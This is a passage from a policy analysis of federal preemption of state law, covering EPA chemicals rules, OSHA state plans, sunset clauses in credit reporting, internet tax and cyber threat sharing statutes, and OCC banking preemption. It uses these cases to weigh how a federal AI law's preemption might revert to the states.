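It is less clear that the trigger gives anyone a reason to keep the EPA on schedule. The pause ends at the deadline or when the agency finishes its work, whichever comes first. If the EPA finishes on time and finds a serious risk, it has no more power over the states the next day than if it had done nothing. Finishing on time brings preemption closer only because the agency can then move on to a final decision.

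Manufacturers have a stronger interest in that final decision because it would give them a national rule, so in theory they should defend the EPA's budget. Yet the agency's 2027 budget request proposed cutting about 61 full-time positions from its chemicals work, and its fee authority nearly lapsed. Manufacturers may not fear state action enough, given how few states have acted.

Meeting a deadline also doesn't show that an evaluation is good. In December 2024 the EPA found that formaldehyde posed an unreasonable risk. A year later it published revised calculations that, by EWG's account, nearly doubled the amount it considers safe to inhale. The agency still intends to write a rule, but if it reversed its finding for some uses, the new finding could displace state restrictions on them, such as New York's ban on formaldehyde in children's products. Only a court could decide whether the science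 was good enough, and the state might be unable to enforce its law in the meantime.

The deadline also does not apply to what the EPA does after it issues a rule. Lasting preemption begins on the rule's effective date and has no end date, even if the EPA never inspects a factory. In March 2026 the agency proposed giving some companies until 2027 to comply with parts of its rules on carbon tetrachloride and perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent. States cannot impose stricter rules of their own during the extra time.

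States can copy the federal requirement into state law and enforce it. Their penalties may not exceed the federal ones, and they may not punish a violation for which the EPA has already imposed an adequate penalty. This lets a state with good inspectors make up for a federal agency that lacks them. A state that thinks the federal limit is too loose has to ask the EPA, which set the limit, for a discretionary waiver.

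## Workplace safety: authority that depends on being "at least as effective"

A state may run its own workplace safety program only if federal officials judge it "at least as effective" as the federal one. That requires a judgment about quality, whereas under chemicals law the date is enough to show whether the EPA still has its exclusive power. The workplace safety condition applies to the states, as in the strip-mining law that the Supreme Court upheld in *Hodel*. A reversion clause would require someone to make the same kind of judgment about a federal agency, and the Labor Department has been trying to make it about states since the early 1970s.

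### Section 18 and its stages

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave the Labor Department power over safety in private workplaces. Its Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes the standards and sends out inspectors. According to the U.S. Code's *State jurisdiction and plans*, Section 18 lets a state regulate any issue for which no federal standard is in effect, much as the car safety statute does. Where a federal standard exists, the state needs an approved plan to regulate.

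The state's standards and enforcement must be at least as effective as OSHA's in providing safe workplaces. The state must also let inspectors enter workplaces without advance notice, employ the qualified staff "necessary" for enforcement, and spend "adequate funds". It must cover state and local government employees, whom federal OSHA does not protect. In return, the federal government pays up to half the cost. Twenty-one states and Puerto Rico run such programs for both private and public employers.

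| Stage | What it takes | Who may enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Initial approval | The plan meets the criteria, or will meet them | The state and OSHA |
| Final approval | At least three years have passed, and the state's actual performance is as effective as OSHA's | The state alone |
| Revocation of final approval | OSHA finds that the state has not kept up | The state and OSHA again |
| Withdrawal of the plan | OSHA finds a "failure to comply substantially" with the plan, after notice and a hearing | OSHA alone |

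What counts as "at least as effective" changes when OSHA adopts new standards. States generally have six months to match a new federal standard and 30 days to match an emergency one, according to OSHA's *Arizona State Plan for Occupational Safety and Health; Proposed Reconsideration and Revocation* (2022). They may also go beyond federal standards. When GAO surveyed the 22 programs for *Workplace Safety and Health* (2013), 17 had standards that differed in substance from OSHA's or covered hazards that OSHA did not.

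### States without an approved plan

Illinois gave up its plan in 1975. It later passed two laws requiring licenses for hazardous waste workers, although OSHA already had a training standard for them. A trade association of waste companies sued, and in *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992) the Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal law preempted the Illinois rules insofar as they regulated worker safety.

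Illinois argued that its laws also protected the public. The majority replied that the Act preempts an unapproved state law that directly and substantially regulates worker safety, even if the law has another purpose, although general laws, such as traffic and fire rules, would usually survive. The justices in the majority disagreed about why the Act preempted the laws. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor and three others inferred preemption from section 18. They reasoned that because states need approval to regulate, Congress must have meant to bar states without approval from adding even protections that do not contradict the federal ones. Justice Anthony Kennedy supplied the fifth vote but thought that section 18 expressly preempted the laws.

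If an AI law's reversion clause let states regain power by applying for it, a court following O'Connor's reasoning could infer that a state that had not applied was barred from regulating any part of the subject. Congress could prevent this by stating in the law that the application procedure does not itself preempt anything.

As with car safety, states without approved plans have more freedom when there is no federal standard than when there is a weak one. The Economic Policy Institute, a research group that favors stronger worker protections, expects the Trump administration to block or weaken a proposed federal standard on extreme heat. If OSHA abandoned the proposal, any state could write its own heat rule, but if OSHA issued a weak standard, only states with approved plans could set a stricter one.

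### How many inspectors are enough

Congress required "necessary" staff without giving a number. The Labor Department at first estimated how many inspectors OSHA would have had if no state ran a program, divided them among the states by workforce size, and asked each state to match its share.

The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, sued, pointing out that the federal figure was artificially low. OSHA's head had told a Senate subcommittee in 1972 that the agency was holding back on hiring until it knew how many states would take part.

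In *AFL-CIO v. Marshall* (1978), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, largely agreed with the unions. Judge Harold Leventhal noted that Congress had written "at least as effective" into the clause on standards but not into the clauses on staff and funding. He called the department's method "rudderless" because a state plan could pass by being slightly better than a poor federal effort. The court let the department keep comparing states with OSHA for the time being, but only as part of a plan to reach "fully effective" enforcement in the foreseeable future.

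The department had already calculated an ideal number of inspectors for each state, and only five of the 21 states with figures met it. Where OSHA did the inspecting, the federal effort reached 23 percent of the ideal. Judge George MacKinnon, who joined the decision, thought it incongruous to demand much more of the states than the federal government would provide in their place.

MacKinnon's objection also matters for AI. A federal AI office could fall well short of an ideal staffing level and still have more qualified people than the states that would take over from it. An absolute benchmark can therefore show that federal enforcement is weak without showing that reversion would improve it.

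### The 1980 benchmarks

The department filed its "fully effective" benchmarks with the trial court in April 1980. California's was 334 safety inspectors and 471 health inspectors, according to OSHA's *California State Plan* (1994). Democrats on the House Education and Workforce Committee count 1,469 federal OSHA inspectors in 1980, the most the agency had ever had. Virginia had 38 safety inspectors and 18 industrial hygienists, who inspect for health hazards. It would have needed 50 safety inspectors and 74 hygienists within five years.

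Virginia had sued a month before the filing, arguing that the right test was whether its program was as effective as OSHA's. By the time a judge ruled, in *Baliles v. Donovan* (1982), the benchmarks had lost most of their force. OSHA had announced in 1981 that it would revise them, and an official had stated under oath that the agency was not requiring states to move toward them. In September 1982 Congress barred the department from using that year's money to require states to have more staff than the federal equivalent. The judge dismissed the case as premature because it was unclear whether OSHA would enforce the benchmarks. He was also troubled that the two sides agreed on the legal question, since the department preferred Virginia's test to the one the D.C. Circuit had imposed on it.

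OSHA and the states began revising the benchmarks together in 1983, starting with the workplaces that a state ought to inspect regularly. For safety, California counted manufacturers with more than ten employees in industries with above-average injury rates, and planned to visit each one every two years. An inspection took 14 hours on average, and an inspector had 1,440 hours a year for inspections, so one inspector could make about 100 visits a year. The state then added staff for complaints, accidents, follow-up visits, and mobile and government work sites.

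| State | Earlier benchmark | Later benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| California | 334 safety, 471 health (1980) | 118 safety, 80 health (proposed in 1994) |
| Oregon | 47 safety, 60 health (1980) | 47 safety, 28 health (proposed in 1992) |
| North Carolina | 50 safety, 27 health (1986) | 64 safety, 50 health (after a review in 1990) |

California's total fell by three-quarters. Part of the reduction probably reflected better data, because the total depends heavily on the hours allowed for each inspection. In a dispute over Michigan's health benchmark, OSHA (1995) observed that an inspector would complete fewer than seven inspections a year if each took 210 hours. Michigan's records gave an average of 27.8 hours, close to the average for all state programs, and OSHA accepted that figure. Still, the states supplied the numbers that determined how many people they had to hire. North Carolina's increase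 shows that revisions could also raise the total.

A state must meet its benchmark to receive final approval, but it can keep running its program without that approval. California's program began in 1973 and still lacked final approval in 2011. The state loses little as a result, since OSHA agreed in 1976 to suspend its own enforcement there. The benchmarks were still in the federal regulations in February 2026, according to the copy on CustomsMobile.

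### The annual evaluations

OSHA also reviews every state program each year, in what it calls a Federal Annual Monitoring Evaluation. In 2011 the Labor Department's internal auditors listed the data that went into the reviews:

- numbers of inspections, violations and penalties, compared with OSHA's own;
- days taken to respond to a complaint and to issue a citation;
- the share of reports of imminent danger answered within one day;
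- staffing against the benchmark, and the time taken to adopt new federal standards;
- injury rates from government surveys.

The list comes from the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Has Not Determined If State OSH Programs Are at Least as Effective* (2011), whose title gives its main finding. Nearly every item on the list counts activity, which can rise without making anyone safer. OSHA had never measured the effect of its own enforcement either, so it had no federal baseline for comparing states. In 2002 the agency declined to define "at least as effective", saying a definition would not be practicable or advisable.

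The annual figures evidently missed many problems that inspectors could find by reading case files. Nevada's program received favorable reviews in 2008, but 25 workers died on the job there between January 2008 and June 2009, and the press sharply criticized how the state handled the deaths. After complaints and questions from Congress, OSHA examined the program on site and found serious operational problems. It then visited 25 other state programs and made more than 650 recommendations.

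Nevada also shows how a regulator measured against its own goals can score higher while inspecting less. In 2011 it made 1,254 inspections, 59 percent of its goal of 2,132. The next year it made 1,203, but its goal had dropped to 1,900, so its score rose to 63 percent.

In replies that Monforton (2010) collected, state officials had a different complaint. California's director of industrial relations objected that the law requires states to be as effective as OSHA, "not the same as" it, and a North Carolina official said much the same. An evaluator that cannot measure effectiveness will tend to check whether state programs resemble the federal one, which penalizes states for trying something new.

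The Inspector General wanted OSHA to measure the effect of state programs on injuries and deaths. OSHA agreed with the aim but correctly warned that relying on outcomes alone would be "extremely problematic". Injury figures were missing for ten of the states it covered, and workplace deaths can fall simply because the economy shrinks. An AI safety office would have even less outcome data, because the catastrophes it is meant to prevent are rare.

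### Arizona

OSHA gave Arizona's state plan final approval in 1985. In 2012 the state legislature passed a weaker rule on falls in home building, which required employers to provide protection at 15 feet instead of the federal 6. After two years of meetings, OSHA proposed in 2014 to revoke final approval. By then the legislature had passed a law that would repeal the weaker rule if OSHA formally rejected it, which OSHA did in February 2015. The agency did not formally close the case until 2019.

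Meanwhile, Arizona fell behind on other requirements. Congress provided for higher federal penalties in 2015, and Arizona had still not matched them six years later. The state adopted a rule on walking surfaces almost three years late. In June 2021 OSHA issued an emergency standard to protect health care workers from COVID-19, and Arizona missed the 30-day deadline for matching it. The state's Industrial Commission suggested that state law barred it from adopting OSHA's emergency standards without making its own finding of grave danger.

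In April 2022 OSHA again proposed to revoke final approval of Arizona's plan. It chose this over withdrawing the whole plan because it thought the state could fix the problems quickly. Revocation would have let federal inspectors work in Arizona again alongside the state's, and OSHA could have restored final approval later.

Arizona opposed the proposal, but it also changed its laws. On July 5, 2022, the last day for comments, the state told OSHA that its penalties would now follow federal increases automatically and that the commission could adopt an emergency standard if either it or OSHA found grave danger. Arizona had also adopted three overdue rules and shown that it had adopted the inspection programs OSHA thought were missing. OSHA reopened the comment period and postponed the hearing, then dropped the proposal in February 2023, as it announced in a second *Arizona State Plan* notice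 (2023).

Both NAHB (2023), the home builders' association, and AIHA (2023), an association of industrial hygienists, backed the decision to leave the plan alone. AIHA also praised the state's work on heat.

The threat of revocation achieved in a few months what six years of annual criticism had not. OSHA could point to specific failures, such as a 15-foot rule and an unadopted penalty scale, and did not have to prove that Arizona's workers were less safe overall. But OSHA was slow to make the threat. Roofers worked under the weaker rule for about three years, and OSHA made its second proposal only after a decade of lapses.

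### Why withdrawal is so rare

GAO's 2013 review describes one full federal takeover, which happened because California's governor cut off money for private-sector enforcement in 1987. OSHA sent about a third of its inspectors and supervisors to the state and stayed until 1989. It kept up its inspections nationally but had to neglect other work, including monitoring other state programs.

After a takeover, OSHA has to pay for the whole program instead of up to half. State and local employees lose their coverage, and any state standards stricter than the federal ones lapse. OSHA may also be unable to make as many inspections as the state did. An official may therefore reasonably leave a program in place even after concluding that it is poor.

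The procedure is also slow, and OSHA officials told GAO that no specific level of failure would lead them to consider withdrawal. Two cases show how much the stage of approval matters. North Carolina had only initial approval when a fire at a chicken-processing plant killed 25 workers in September 1991. Federal inspectors had authority there again the next month. Hawaii, which had final approval, cut its program roughly in half in 2009. OSHA wrote to the governor in September 2010, but the state did not give up final approval until February 2012, and the two governments took seven more months to agree on who would enforce what.

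GAO recommended that OSHA set time limits for stepping in when a state fails to produce a plan to fix its problems. OSHA accepted the recommendation but cited limited resources and legal obstacles to moving quickly. Outsiders can petition OSHA to act, but OSHA decides. In 1978 and 1980, unions asked it to withdraw its approval of Virginia's safety plan, and it refused in 1981. In December 2023, a union petitioned against South Carolina's plan. Barab (2023), a former deputy head of OSHA, complained that the agency had the data to find the flaws itself but had left the job to a union.

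If a reversion clause could only end the national rule, whoever had to decide whether to trigger it would be in a similar position. The problems would be different, since developers would face a patchwork of state laws and states would need trained staff at once, but they would still be a reason to excuse poor performance for another year. OSHA has been more willing to use the intermediate step, in which both the federal and state governments enforce. It took that step in North Carolina, negotiated it in Hawaii and threatened it twice in Arizona.

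Congress could write that step into an AI law. If a benchmark were missed, state officials could first enforce the federal rules without waiting for federal action. States would regain the power to write their own rules only if the failure lasted, say, another year. The law could also set a deadline for ruling on whether the benchmark was missed, with state enforcement starting automatically if no ruling came. The agency then could not avoid the question for a decade.

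## Preemption with an expiry date: credit reports, internet taxes and cyber threat sharing

After fifty years, OSHA still has trouble judging whether a state's enforcement is good enough. A drafter can avoid that problem by giving preemption an end date, as the June 2026 House draft did with its three-year sunset. Congress had already done this in statutes on credit reports, internet taxes and cyber threat sharing. It later made the first two permanent and keeps extending the third for a few months at a time.

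| Statute | State law it displaces | First expiry date | Time without preemption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act amendments, 1996 | Rules on seven credit-reporting subjects | January 1, 2004 | None | Permanent since 2003 |
| Internet Tax Freedom Act, 1998 | Taxes on internet access | October 2001 | Five weeks, then 13 months | Permanent since 2016 |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 2015 | Laws that restrict sharing of threat data | September 30, 2025 | Six weeks, then several days | Expires December 11, 2026 |

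### Credit reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates the companies that compile people's borrowing records and sell them to lenders. It generally displaces only state laws that are inconsistent with it. In 1996 Congress also barred states from adding requirements on seven subjects, including how companies under common ownership share customer information and what lenders must do when they supply data to credit bureaus.

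Lenders had asked for time to adjust to the federal changes before facing new state laws. Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada, the lead sponsor, agreed on the understanding that the preemption would be temporary, and Congress set it to expire on January 1, 2004.

According to Mondaq's *The FACT Acts Effect on Federal Preemption*, the credit reporting sunset clause spared only state laws enacted after January 1, 2004, that protected consumers better than the federal Act did. California and several other states had already passed or were preparing limits on information sharing, as FindLaw's *New Law Extends Fair Credit Reporting Act Preemption* notes. Read literally, the clause would not have revived a law passed in 2003, so the state would have had to pass it again. If an AI statute used the same wording, SB 53 would stay preempted after the sunset because California enacted it in 2025, before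 the sunset date.

Companies began campaigning for renewal well before the deadline. In March 2003 the credit bureau TransUnion had a panel of lenders explain the effects of a lapse to legislative representatives. CU Times' *TransUnion says extension of FCRA federal exemption critical to reliable credit reporting* (2003) reports one panelist's warning that people with the same credit history could pay different prices for a loan depending on their state. A report commissioned by the Financial Services Roundtable, a trade group, predicted that losing uniform standards would cut U.S. GDP by 2 percent.

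Testimony from Vermont gave some reason to doubt that prediction. Its assistant attorney general, Julie Brill, told a House subcommittee to let the preemption lapse. She argued that the credit system was not uniform anyway, and that states like hers, which already had stricter laws, had not suffered as a result. But state officials were divided. FreedomWorks' *Privacy Interests Debate Credit-Reporting Law* describes national associations of state insurance and banking regulators, along with the Federal Reserve, as opposing a lapse.

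The House Financial Services Committee held six hearings and approved a renewal bill by 61 votes to 3. The bill's consumer provisions included a free credit report every year, access to credit scores, fraud alerts for victims of identity theft and limits on the use of medical information. In the floor debate, published by GovInfo, Representative Paul Kanjorski of Pennsylvania supported extending the preemption but did not think Congress should make it permanent.

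Congress made the temporary preemption of some state credit reporting laws permanent in the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act, which President Bush signed on December 4, 2003. The Act also preempted some state laws on identity theft (Welborn, *Fair Credit Reporting Act*, 2003). Consumer Reports (2013) called the permanent extension "the biggest loss for consumers" in the Act.

The new law came four weeks before the old preemption expired, but Congress had not fixed a date for the new preemption to begin, so the states might still have regained their power briefly. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission prevented this by choosing December 31, the day before the expiry. The Federal Reserve Board's *Request for comment on rules to establish effective dates for certain provisions* (2003) explains that they did so without taking comments first, to avoid confusion about which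 state laws applied.

### Internet taxes

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states from taxing internet access or imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce for three years, the same period as in the June 2026 AI draft. Supporters of AI preemption often cite the act as a model. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, objects that the act covered one well-defined activity, while the 2025 AI moratorium would have covered almost any computational tool.

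Like the moratorium, the tax ban had no federal rule behind it. Congress itself was not regulating or taxing internet access, so there was no federal enforcement for a performance-based trigger to measure.

Internet and telephone companies lobbied to renew the ban on taxing internet access, while state and local governments worried about their revenue. Congress extended the ban several times and twice let it lapse. The longer lapse began in November 2003 and lasted 13 months, but Congress backdated the renewal to cover it, so a state that had started taxing internet access during the lapse could not count on keeping the tax.

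In 2016 Congress made the ban permanent. It also set a mid-2020 end date for an exemption that had let some states keep taxes they were already collecting in 1998. The permanent ban therefore took more power from the states than the temporary one had, as happened with credit reports.

### Cyber threat sharing

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) lets companies voluntarily share signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website, with each other or with the federal government. It shields companies that follow its rules from lawsuits and antitrust liability.

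The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 affects state law mostly as a by-product. Companies may monitor their systems and share threat data "notwithstanding any other provision of law", even where a state privacy law forbids it. The Act also expressly overrides state laws that restrict the activities it authorizes. States may not release the shared information under their public-records laws (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026).

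The Act was to be in effect from December 18, 2015, to September 30, 2025. A second clause, reprinted in Justia's *Effective period* (2019), kept the protections for anything companies had shared before the end date.

Congress missed the date during a government shutdown, and the Act lapsed until November 12. State law immediately applied to threat sharing again. Since 2015, 22 states had passed broad privacy laws, many of which restrict the sharing of data such as internet addresses and location, according to *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Those laws were already in force for other purposes, so the states didn't have to pass anything new once the exception for threat sharing ended.

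The change mattered less than it might have, because most of the state laws have their own exceptions for preventing and investigating attacks. California's exception is narrower and covers only disclosures to law enforcement, so companies that shared data nationally had to consider California separately. DWT advised companies to consider suspending any sharing that might break a law.

Most organizations seem to have kept sharing threat data during the lapse. Errol Weiss, the security chief of a group through which health care organizations exchange threat data, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing* that the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among its members, but that organizations had become less willing to share with the federal government. He also thought federal agencies were sending out less information,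 which he blamed on both staff cuts and the lapse. Michael Daniel, who runs a similar group for security companies, told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change", but that the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers.

The six-week lapse in the autumn gave state legislatures no real chance to write laws on the subject, and they had little reason to, since Congress was expected to renew the Act. The Act lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026. On February 3 Congress extended it to September 30, and Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* describes the extension as retroactive to the original expiry date. If so, a company that had kept sharing threat information through the autumn would have regained its protection for that period.

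A stopgap funding law in September 2026 moved the cyber threat sharing law's expiry date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Led by the Business Roundtable, 35 business groups asked Congress on November 1 to use the annual defense bill to extend the law for ten more years. The House version includes the extension, but the Senate version does not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

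### Who gains from a deadline

These statutes suggest that a sunset mainly sets a date for renewal. Preemption never lapsed in credit reporting. It did lapse in the other two cases, but Congress largely undid the lapses by making the renewals retroactive.

The explanation is partly political. By the time a preemption clause expires, companies have built their business around the single rule and can call its end a disruption. States have no program running and often no law on the books, so they can only promise to do something useful later. Voters rarely notice either way. Representative Steven LaTourette of Ohio told the House in 2003 that people at home were not talking to him about the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and he took their silence as proof that the system was working.

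State legislators also have to guess whether preemption will really end on the expiry date. Suppose the June draft had become law at the end of 2026. A legislator in Albany in 2029 would have to decide whether to spend a session on an AI law that Congress might displace again before it took effect. Chemicals law discourages states in the same way, though the EPA's missed deadlines have left them an opening to act for years.

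Defenders of sunsets can fairly reply that an expiry date is meant to do more than return power to the states. It also forces Congress to review the law and gives opponents something to bargain with. The credit-reporting renewal supports this argument. At an early hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, one member expected legislation that year because key provisions were about to expire. Lenders needed a bill, and consumer advocates and their allies in Congress used it to win free credit reports and new protections against identity theft. Lenders would have had much less reason to accept those duties if the 1996 preemption had been permanent.

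When Congress made the preemption permanent, however, it gave up the deadline that had produced the new protections, so the bargain could not be repeated. Kanjorski's position, which would have kept the deadline for another round, looks better in hindsight. Consumer groups that now want stricter rules on the preempted subjects have to persuade Congress to act without an expiry date.

The record on cyber threat sharing is much less encouraging, because the deadline gave bargaining power mainly to one senator. Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, has refused to allow a long extension unless it comes with a ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the government's past contacts with those companies, including contacts by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is separate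 from the 2015 law with the same initials. The White House, the House committee and most of the industry want the law renewed. A change in the Senate committee's leadership in 2027 could break the deadlock, but by then Congress will have faced four expiry dates in under 15 months.

Those deadlines have not led Congress to re-examine the law either. DWT noted that the November 2025 extension changed only the end date. The Act does not specifically address AI, and Daniel thinks it should cover things like distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. He wants a medium-length extension to give Congress time for the update. Deadlines every few months take up the time lawmakers would need to improve the law.

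Letting preemption end would also be less risky if Congress could quickly restore it. Fu and Phillips-Robins give an example from food labeling. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect in 2016, and within a month President Obama had signed a federal law displacing it. Congress could likewise let preemption of state AI laws expire and step in if a state went too far, but it might not act as fast. It moved quickly against Vermont because the food industry was alarmed and no committee chair stood in the way. The stalemate over threat sharing shows that even a popular law can be delayed for a long time when a committee chair opposes it.

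For AI, a three-year sunset would probably work like the credit-reporting deadline. Developers would want the national rule renewed, and people who thought the federal rules were weak could ask for stronger ones in exchange. A permanent ceiling like the one in the FRONTIER Act gives critics no comparable leverage. But the deadline would not make Congress check whether the Under Secretary had read the incident reports or licensed any IVOs. House members who spoke for renewal in 2003 talked mostly about cheap credit and identity theft, and a later Congress could renew an AI law after talking mostly about competition with China.

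A few changes in wording would make the expiry date more credible to the states. Congress could let states pass AI laws during the final year of preemption, to take effect on the day it ends, so that legislatures would not have to start from nothing afterward. It could also have existing state laws apply again on that day, which the 1996 credit-reporting clause did not do. And it could require GAO to report on federal enforcement six months before preemption ends, so that members would have the evidence when they voted on an extension. None of these changes would bind a later Congress, which could still extend the preemption the night before it expired, or backdate an extension a year later.

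## Banking: preemption when federal enforcement is weak

In the 2000s, a federal regulator displaced state mortgage lending laws and brought few public cases against the banks it supervised, but maintained that it was protecting borrowers in less visible ways. The dispute was over how well federal officials did their job, which an expiry date does not measure. Congress later gave power back to the states without writing a reversion clause, and the first serious test of that arrangement began in 2025.

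### The 2004 rules

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury Department, charters and supervises national banks. States charter other banks. Beginning with North Carolina in 1999, states passed predatory lending laws that restricted practices such as prepayment penalties and loans to people who could not repay them.

In January 2004 the OCC decided that most of these laws did not apply to national banks. Its rule, *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004), displaced any state law that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" a national bank's use of its federal powers. National banks still had to follow state law on matters such as contracts, zoning and crime. The rule also covered the banks' operating subsidiaries, including mortgage companies with state charters. Congress had passed no new statute, so the agency relied on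 its general power to write rules and on an old provision about real estate loans.

The OCC's case for uniformity had some merit. Six banks had told the agency that it cost them about $44 million to start complying with a single California law on warnings about minimum credit card payments. After Georgia passed a strict lending law, investors stopped buying certain Georgia mortgages and many lenders left the state.

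In place of the state laws, the OCC barred national banks from making consumer loans based mainly on what the bank could get by foreclosing, without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. It also prohibited unfair and deceptive lending practices, but conceded that it had no authority to define those practices by regulation. State legislatures could restrict particular loan terms, so the federal rules were less specific than much of the state law they replaced.

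A companion rule also stopped state officials from suing national banks under state laws that still applied to those banks. Most of the state officials GAO asked in 2006 thought the preemption rules had limited what they could do for consumers.

### Counting cases

Critics pointed out that the OCC seldom punished banks. Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor at George Washington University, counts 13 public orders against national banks for breaking consumer protection laws from 1995 to 2007, most of them against small banks. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House*, Wilmarth (2010) compares this with the more than 4,000 enforcement actions that state bank regulators took over abusive lending in 2003 alone. The comparison is lopsided because the states were policing many mortgage companies and brokers that the OCC did not supervise.

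The Comptroller, John Dugan, gave a higher figure, telling a House committee that the OCC had taken more than 100 formal consumer protection actions since 2002 (Dugan, 2007, *Testimony of John C. Dugan*). His total included matters such as flood insurance and information security, which may explain much of the gap. Only ten cases since 2000 had used the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and two of those concerned mortgages. One of the two, in 2003, returned a little over $100,000 to about 30 borrowers.

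Dugan's main reply was that formal cases were the wrong thing to count, because the OCC's approach was "supervision first, enforcement if necessary". Some of the largest banks had more than 50 examiners on site at all times. These examiners could read internal reports and press managers to fix a problem before it spread. Banks usually complied, and the public seldom heard about it. According to a press release from the OCC (2007), he also warned that there could be "too many cops on the same beat", and that states would leave worse lenders unwatched if they spent their time on national banks.

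He was right that a regulator who corrects problems early may have few cases to bring. But so will one who does nothing, and because bank supervision is confidential, a state legislator could not tell which kind the OCC was. Wilmarth also notes that the OCC is funded by fees from national banks, with the largest paying most. Three big banks switched to national charters in 2004 and 2005, bringing $1 trillion in assets and a 15 percent increase in the agency's budget. Preemption was one of the attractions of a national charter, so the agency had an interest in keeping it broad.

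### What happened to the loans

Loan defaults are a better test than case counts. In *The Preemption Effect* (2010), Ding, Quercia and colleagues studied about 1.1 million mortgages made from 2002 to 2006 and recorded which fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008.

Lending standards were slipping everywhere, so comparing defaults before and after 2004 would not have isolated the effect of preemption. The study instead compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey state law after 2004, and compared states that had strong lending laws with states that did not. It controlled for credit scores, house prices and unemployment. If preemption mattered, national banks' loans should have worsened more than the independent companies' loans in the states with strong laws.

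That is what they found for fixed-rate refinancing. Before the rules, national banks' loans in strong-law states had 35 percent lower odds of default than their loans elsewhere. Afterward, the difference shrank to 14 percent. After adjusting for the trend among independent companies, they found that preemption had raised the odds of default by about 20 percent.

The researchers found almost no effect on adjustable-rate refinancing, about 1 percent for loans made in 2004 and zero for later ones. National banks' loans for buying homes did no worse than the market trend. The researchers suggest that this is because state laws mostly targeted refinancing, which is plausible but does not explain the adjustable-rate result. The data left out loans that banks kept on their own books and any loan that had ended before December 2006, so the earliest failures are missing.

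Di Maggio and Kermani's *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (December 2014 draft) compares counties where national banks did the most lending with those where they did the least in states with predatory lending laws, using the same comparison in other states as a check. It estimates that preemption raised annual lending by 18 percent from 2004 to 2006. Delinquencies were about 30 percent lower during the boom, because easy credit let struggling households borrow to avoid falling behind on payments, and higher by a similar amount in the bust.

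The OCC example shows a risk of tying preemption to outcomes. An inspector checking delinquency rates in 2005 would have concluded that the OCC's rules were working well, and a reversion clause based on those rates would have returned power to the states only after the damage was done.

The OCC denied that preemption had caused the crisis. In *Statement of John C. Dugan*, Dugan (2010) told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that national banks and their subsidiaries made only 10.6 percent of subprime loans from 2005 to 2007. Of their subprime and other below-prime loans, 22 percent entered foreclosure, compared with 25.7 percent across the market. Lenders under state authority made 72 percent of such loans.

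The commission was not persuaded and concluded that the OCC's preemption ended up "preventing adequate protection for borrowers" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump's New Bank Regulator*, 2017). Wilmarth cites a higher estimate of 19.2 percent for national banks' share of subprime loans in 2006, and adds that preemption gave lenders a way to escape state oversight. In 2006 Iowa's banking regulator sued Okoboji Mortgage for refusing to cooperate with an investigation. The company promptly sold itself to Wells Fargo and claimed immunity from the state.

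Both sides can be right. National banks made too few of the worst loans for preemption to have been the main cause of the crisis, but some of the loans they did make became riskier once state law no longer applied. Dugan's 72 percent figure is also a reason for supporters of reversion to be cautious, because most of the bad loans came from lenders that the states had the power to regulate, and many states had regulated them weakly or late.

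### The Supreme Court lets the states sue

In 2005 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, wrote to several large national banks, including Citigroup and Wells Fargo, to ask for more information about their mortgage lending. Their published data appeared to show that they gave high-interest mortgages to Black and Hispanic borrowers much more often than to white ones. The OCC and a bank trade group sued to stop him and won in the lower courts.

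Everyone agreed that New York's law against lending discrimination applied to the banks, but the OCC claimed the sole power to enforce it. The agency relied on an 1864 statute that gives only the federal government "visitorial powers" over national banks, roughly the power to inspect and supervise them.

In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the OCC by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that supervising a corporation is different from enforcing the law against it. States could not inspect national banks or demand their records administratively, but they could sue them in court for breaking state law. He called the OCC's alternative bizarre, writing that "[t]he bark remains, but the bite does not," because state law would stay on the books with no state able to enforce it.

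Two years earlier, in *Watters v. Wachovia Bank*, the Court had upheld the OCC's protection of bank subsidiaries from state regulators. Three justices who sided with the agency in that case voted against it in *Cuomo*. Wilmarth attributes the change to the financial crisis, which had since pushed Wachovia into a hurried sale. He admits that this is an inference. He was also not a neutral observer, because he was the main author of a brief supporting New York.

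### What Dodd-Frank changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to write and enforce federal consumer finance rules. It also took away much of the OCC's freedom to decide how far national banks were exempt from state law.

| | Under the 2004 rules | Under Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| When federal banking law displaces a state consumer finance law | If the law would "obstruct, impair, or condition" a bank's powers | If it discriminates against national banks, or "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers |
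| How the OCC decides | By whole categories of state law | Case by case, with substantial evidence on the record for each finding |
| Later review | None required | Public review of each finding at least every five years |
| Bank subsidiaries | Protected like the bank | Subject to state law |
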